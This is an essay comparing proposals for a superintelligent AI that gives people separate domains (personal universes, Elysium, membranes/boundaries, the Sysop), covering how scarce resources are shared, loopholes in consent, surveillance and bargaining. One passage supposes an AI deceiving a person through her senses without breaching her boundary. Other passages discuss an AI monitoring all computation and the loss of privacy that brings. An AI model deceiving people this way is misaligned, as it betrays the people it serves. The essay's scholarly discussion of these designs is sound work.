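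*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person their own simulated universe. The paper divides the problem of aligning an AI with humanity's values into three steps: learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy assumes that researchers will solve the first step and proposes skipping the second. An AI would keep adjusting each universe to suit its one user, who could be a king, a slave or a villain. The other characters would behave like people but have no experiences. Users could be uploaded minds, or they could keep their bodies while robots looked after them. Yampolskiy thinks they should probably forget that they are in a simulation.

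*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), a LessWrong post, combines separate worlds with extrapolation. Each person has an AI "advocate" that works out what they would want and builds a utopia to match. People can pool their resources to share a utopia. A few baseline rules apply everywhere. Nobody may torture anyone who doesn't want it, nobody may use a utopia as a weapon, and every mind that an advocate creates must enthusiastically consent to its creation.

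Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, starts from divisions that already exist, such as skin, the walls of a house or a national border. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists the four posts in which Critch set out this account in 2022. The third defines a boundary as a kind of Markov blanket, a layer that carries all the influence between the inside of something and the rest of the world. For a person, let *V* be the state of their insides, *P* the parts that take things in, such as eyes and ears, *A* the parts that act, such as hands, and *E* the environment. The information that gets in by some other route than *P* is

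I(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*),

where a prime marks the next moment and I stands for mutual information. This is how much better you could predict the person's next state and actions by looking at the environment, if you already knew the current state of the person and their boundary. When Karim shouts at Ruth, the sound reaches her through her ears, so it adds nothing. A device that bypassed her senses and gave her one of two moods at random would add one bit.

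*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* treats a low figure as a sign that nobody has pierced the boundary. It also asks which harms the measure would miss. Lying is one such harm, since an AI could deceive Ruth through what she sees and hears.

| Design | What a person may do | What the AI prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sysop | anything with their own share of matter | attacking others, or creating and abusing a sentient being |
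| Personal universes | anything inside their own simulation | sabotaging other universes or the computers that run them |
| Elysium | live in a utopia of their advocate's making, alone or with others | unwanted torture, utopias used as weapons, minds created without consent |
| Boundaries | run their own body, home or group | reaching inside someone else's boundary except through its normal openings |

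### Sharing out what is scarce

Under the Sysop, each of the six billion people alive when the AI took over could choose between staying on Earth and uploading with a six-billionth of the Solar System. Yudkowsky thought it fair to leave the whole Earth to those who stayed if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. The Earth's share is about three millionths, so 18,000 people would be enough.

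An AI that redivided everything whenever somebody new came along would reward people for copying themselves. If Ruth, Karim and Lotte each had a third and Ruth made seven copies of herself, she and her copies would have eight tenths. Yudkowsky's solution was to divide the matter once and keep track of ownership from then on. Anyone who created a new person would have to give them a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power from their own share. If Ruth had 100 units and the minimum was ten, she could make up to nine copies. Like Inheritance Day, though, the scheme favours people alive when the division happens, since those born later would be sure of only the minimum.

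Simulation makes many scarce things plentiful, since everyone can have a house with the same view, but computing power remains scarce. Yampolskiy leaves allocating it to a superintelligence in charge of the physical world, and lists this among the proposal's unsolved problems. Roko suggests that an AI could impose equal budgets. Critch's boundaries protect what people already have, so Lotte gets no water if the only well is inside Ruth's garden wall. None of the designs can help Intef and Ahmose, because a simulation could contain a perfect copy of either temple but not the original stones.

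### Living together on different terms

Some people want to share a world but disagree about how to run it. Simulation would settle some of these disagreements, since the same courtyard could look bright to Ruth and dark to Lotte. It wouldn't help if Ruth wanted Lotte to join her prayers, because that wish is about Lotte herself.

Yampolskiy lets people share a universe if they accept a common set of values. Each then gets a slightly worse fit than they would alone, so the paper says they need a "divorce" option. That option also affects the terms they agree on. Suppose Ruth and Lotte value three arrangements like this:

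| | Living apart | Together, Ruth's rules | Together, Lotte's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Lotte | 80 | 70 | 90 |

Lotte would rather live alone than by Ruth's rules, so if they live together, it will be by Lotte's rules. Neither woman forces the other, and both gain, but Lotte sets the terms because she has less to lose by leaving.

A perfect private universe would improve the left-hand column for everyone. If living apart were worth 95 to each of them, they would part, even though their friendship might otherwise have been good. Roko expects this to happen a lot, and doubts that many people would spend long with present-day humans when they could have company made to suit them. In another online discussion, a critic of private utopias pointed out that people spend a huge part of their lives competing for status, and wondered how they would manage in isolation. An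 AI could supply rivals who only pretended to mind losing, but if people wanted rivals who really minded, it would have to create them.

### Victims inside a domain

The Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse a sentient being, whatever rules the local community had. Yampolskiy avoids the problem by filling each universe with characters who feel nothing, so a user who wants to be a tyrant would hurt no one. But Yampolskiy also wants these universes to be so realistic that no test from inside could distinguish them from the physical world. A character's screams would then be no evidence of whether it felt pain. The AI would need another way to tell which characters were sentient, and if it mistook sentient characters for unfeeling ones, a sadistic user could abuse as many of them as the computer could run.

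Elysium relies on consent, which is a weak protection when the person asking for it also designs the person who gives it. Cederborg illustrated this in the comments on Roko's post:

1. Bob wants an ethical AI to build his utopia, and he thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate looks for a way to hurt him within the rules.
2. The advocate designs OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in certain other circumstances. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself.
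3. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically.
4. He then suffers horribly because of the way his own mind works. Nobody tortures him.

The advocate hasn't broken any rule, and it can make as many OldSteves as it has room for.

Roko replied that this would be a problem only if the advocates were much more powerful than the AIs that police them, and that separate utopias should need little policing anyway, because most crime happens between people who live near each other. Cederborg answered that the example already assumed perfect enforcement. This seems right, because stronger policing doesn't help if nothing illegal has happened. Roko also suggested that created people should receive a neutral education about the other utopias and a chance to leave. But this wouldn't help OldSteve, who doesn't lack information and would still suffer after leaving.

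Roko conceded that there is no neat line between torture and unwise consent. In one of Roko's examples, a man fills a volcano lair with companions whose only purpose is to live with him. They are happy enough, though he has arguably harmed them. But an AI that stopped him from creating them would have denied them lives they would have enjoyed. Roko's best suggestion was to require informed consent and also check how much of a created being's life is miserable. The second check would catch OldSteve, as long as the AI could measure misery without relying on his verdict.

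Cederborg makes a similar objection to boundaries in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024). An AI that wanted to hurt Steve could create minds he cares about and hurt them without telling him. Nothing inside his boundary would change, so the measure of infiltration would be zero. The new minds would have their own boundaries, but if the AI built suffering into them from the start, that suffering wouldn't have to cross those boundaries either.

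### Watching every domain

A rule against creating victims also requires somebody to look for them. The critic in the 2012 LessWrong thread accepted such surveillance, but it would have to go much further once people had enlarged their minds. Someone whose brain was a million tonnes of computing material might be able to simulate everyone alive in 2012 in enough detail for the simulations to count as people. To rule this out by observation, the AI would have to monitor everything that brain calculated, which would leave its owner with no private thoughts.

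One participant hoped that the AI would need to inspect each person only once. The self-destroying inspector would predict whether the person would ever do anything terrible and report only "safe" or "unsafe". The other participant had three objections. Predicting a complicated mind might take as much matter as the mind itself, so the AI could end up using half of all matter. Predictions become less accurate over time, so the AI would have to come back and check. And even a tiny error rate might be too high if one missed person could build a rival AI. The objector thought constant observation might use fewer resources, and the AI could destroy the evidence as soon as it had analysed it. The objector also suggested, with a smile, that the AI could tax everyone for the cost of predicting them and charge those who accepted surveillance much less.

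These remedies limit what the AI reveals, but not what it looks at. They also don't settle who defines "unsafe". If a majority defined it to include blasphemy, the inspector would report Steve with a single bit.

Separate domains therefore don't provide the privacy they seem to offer. Yudkowsky hoped that the Sysop's presence would be "utterly unobtrusive", and it might well go unnoticed. But a person who objected to being watched at all would still have a complaint, and could not avoid being watched by moving to another domain.

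### What happens in someone else's world

Karim never heard Ruth's prayers through the wall, so he would have the same complaint if she prayed in another universe. Yampolskiy concludes that personal universes are strictly better for all possible agents except those who want other people to have less suitable universes. That exception includes every fanatic in the earlier examples, and arguably Karim too.

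Roko suggested letting people give up resources to stop what they can't bear. If one person devotes some quantity of resources to a computation, anyone else may give up the same quantity to prevent it, and the AI destroys both quantities. Nobody would then need to attack the whole system to stop one thing inside it, and since both sides lose resources, they would have a reason to negotiate first.

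Cederborg showed how this could fail badly. Suppose everyone has one unit of resources, and ten people with modest tastes dislike nine others. The ten can burn nine of their units to cancel everything the nine own. The nine die, and the ten live on a tenth of a unit each, which is all they want. Likewise, in a population of 100, a majority of 55 could burn 45 units to cancel the minority's 45 and still have ten left. Requiring people to burn their own resources to cancel someone else's protects a minority only from opponents who would rather use those resources for something else.

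Roko replied that a majority that hostile would prevent anyone from building Elysium, and that the system should forbid threats. Cederborg answered that the majority in the example acts without making any threats. Today's voters also might not oppose a project even if their extrapolated advocates would later want something crueller. Cederborg's argument is stronger, but the flaw is in the payment scheme, which Elysium could do without.

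Roko also suggested a "cosmic block", which would hide people from each other so completely that Bob's advocate wouldn't know Steve existed. In response to an earlier suggestion of this kind, Cederborg had said that fanatics who want every heretic punished don't need to know their names. Hiding Steve would also damage everyone who had known him, because the AI would have to delete all memories of meeting him or talking about him. Two friends who had almost fallen out over Steve would no longer know why they had been cold to each other. The advocates would then have to extrapolate people's wishes from the remaining memories.

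A more promising method came up in the other discussion of private utopias, where a researcher proposed bargaining in two rounds. Let *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) be person *i*'s satisfaction, where *x*ᵢ stands for that person's own experiences, *x*₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and *y* for whatever nobody experiences directly. In the first round, the AI replaces it with

max *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*), taken over all possible *x*₋ᵢ.

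In the first round, each person bargains as if everyone else already lived exactly as the bargainer would like, so no one has a reason to use bargaining power to influence other people's lives. The result becomes the fallback for a second round, in which everyone's full preferences count.

Suppose Ruth gains 10 from praying, and Karim loses 4 when she does it. She also stages bullfights in her world, from which she gains 1 and he loses 5, while he puts on plays that mock her religion, from which he gains 1 and she loses 5. In the first round, everyone keeps everything. In the second, they agree to drop both the bullfights and the plays, and each gains 4 overall. Ruth goes on praying unless Karim offers her something worth more than 10 to her. The method has the same structure as Vallentyne's two steps for suspect preferences but doesn't need a list of which preferences are suspect. It also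 prevents a majority disgusted by gay sex from banning it everywhere, as the researcher wanted.

A commenter immediately found a gap in this proposal. Someone may want his own experiences to include watching a detailed simulation of Steve in pain. Because that wish is about his own life, he could secure it in the first round, and Steve would have to bargain to stop it in the second. The researcher would forbid simulating any existing person without that person's permission, but that brings back the problem of OldSteve, who isn't quite Steve.

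Cederborg points out that Steve would be safe if his boundary covered everything he cares about, but an AI couldn't do the same for everyone. For example, two people may care deeply about what happens to the same historical monument. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* instead extends each boundary only far enough to meet Cederborg's general requirement that people should influence which preferences about them an AI adopts. This doesn't produce contradictions, because an AI can always decline to adopt a preference, but it doesn't guarantee that Steve will like what happens to the monument.

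Critch had also hoped that boundaries could provide a negotiating fallback that billions of people would accept in advance. Cederborg thinks people like Bob make this impossible, just as they rule out every Pareto improvement. A commenter replied that nobody should be trying to satisfy everyone, and preferred "the loosest, smallest libertarian world government that prevents catastrophe", with ordinary countries making their own laws inside it. This reply is sensible and close to Nozick's framework, but such a government would rely on force wherever people like Bob refused to accept it.

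### Children, and who counts as a person

In these designs, everyone chooses or receives a domain except children, who are born into somebody else's. Nozick saw that children would have to learn about other communities, and that some parents would think it vital to prevent this. In an essay about an archipelago of voluntary communities, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes requiring every child to take a class in which a representative of the central government describes the other islands and explains how to ask to leave. This is probably the best available rule, though it overrides parents' wishes on the subject they may care about most. Yampolskiy recommends that people forget their universe is a simulation, and the rule can't work for them because they don't know there is anywhere else to go.

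A baby given a separate domain couldn't ask to leave it. In the 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky used babies to argue against starting from individual wishes. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and that plan exists only in its genes and its parents' minds. An AI that extrapolated the baby's volition on its own might therefore guide it towards becoming a sort of super-infant while its parents wept. People with severe brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise not want what the rest of us would call rescue. Yudkowsky asked a hypothetical critic of majority tyranny, "are you sure you don't want a tyranny of the 95% majority?", because he suspected that 95 per cent of people would want the AI to overrule individual volition in such cases.

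Giving each person a separate domain also requires the programmers to decide in advance who gets one, with no appeal for anyone left out. If the AI instead starts from the combined volition of everyone alive, humanity can decide later whether to include chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky's main worry was that nobody could correct such mistakes. People in separate domains would have no shared process for rewriting the rules that separate them, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. He had once been a libertarian who would have banned even the slightest unwanted effect of one person on another. By 2004 he thought such effects were a deep part of human life, and he no longer trusted himself to abolish them for everybody.

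A correspondent told Yudkowsky it was disturbing that a majority's volition could coerce individuals who only wanted control over themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that it could, but replied that choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf would also be an imposition. He said the most a programmer could decently do was appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off.

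His argument is strong against rules that nobody can ever amend, but starting collectively carries a similar risk. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80 per cent of people formed one coherent bloc, they might use the first round to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, who would then have no say in any later round. A design with separate domains could include a procedure for amending its rules. If everyone had to agree, almost no amendment would pass, but if a majority was enough, that majority could end the separation between domains whenever it wanted.
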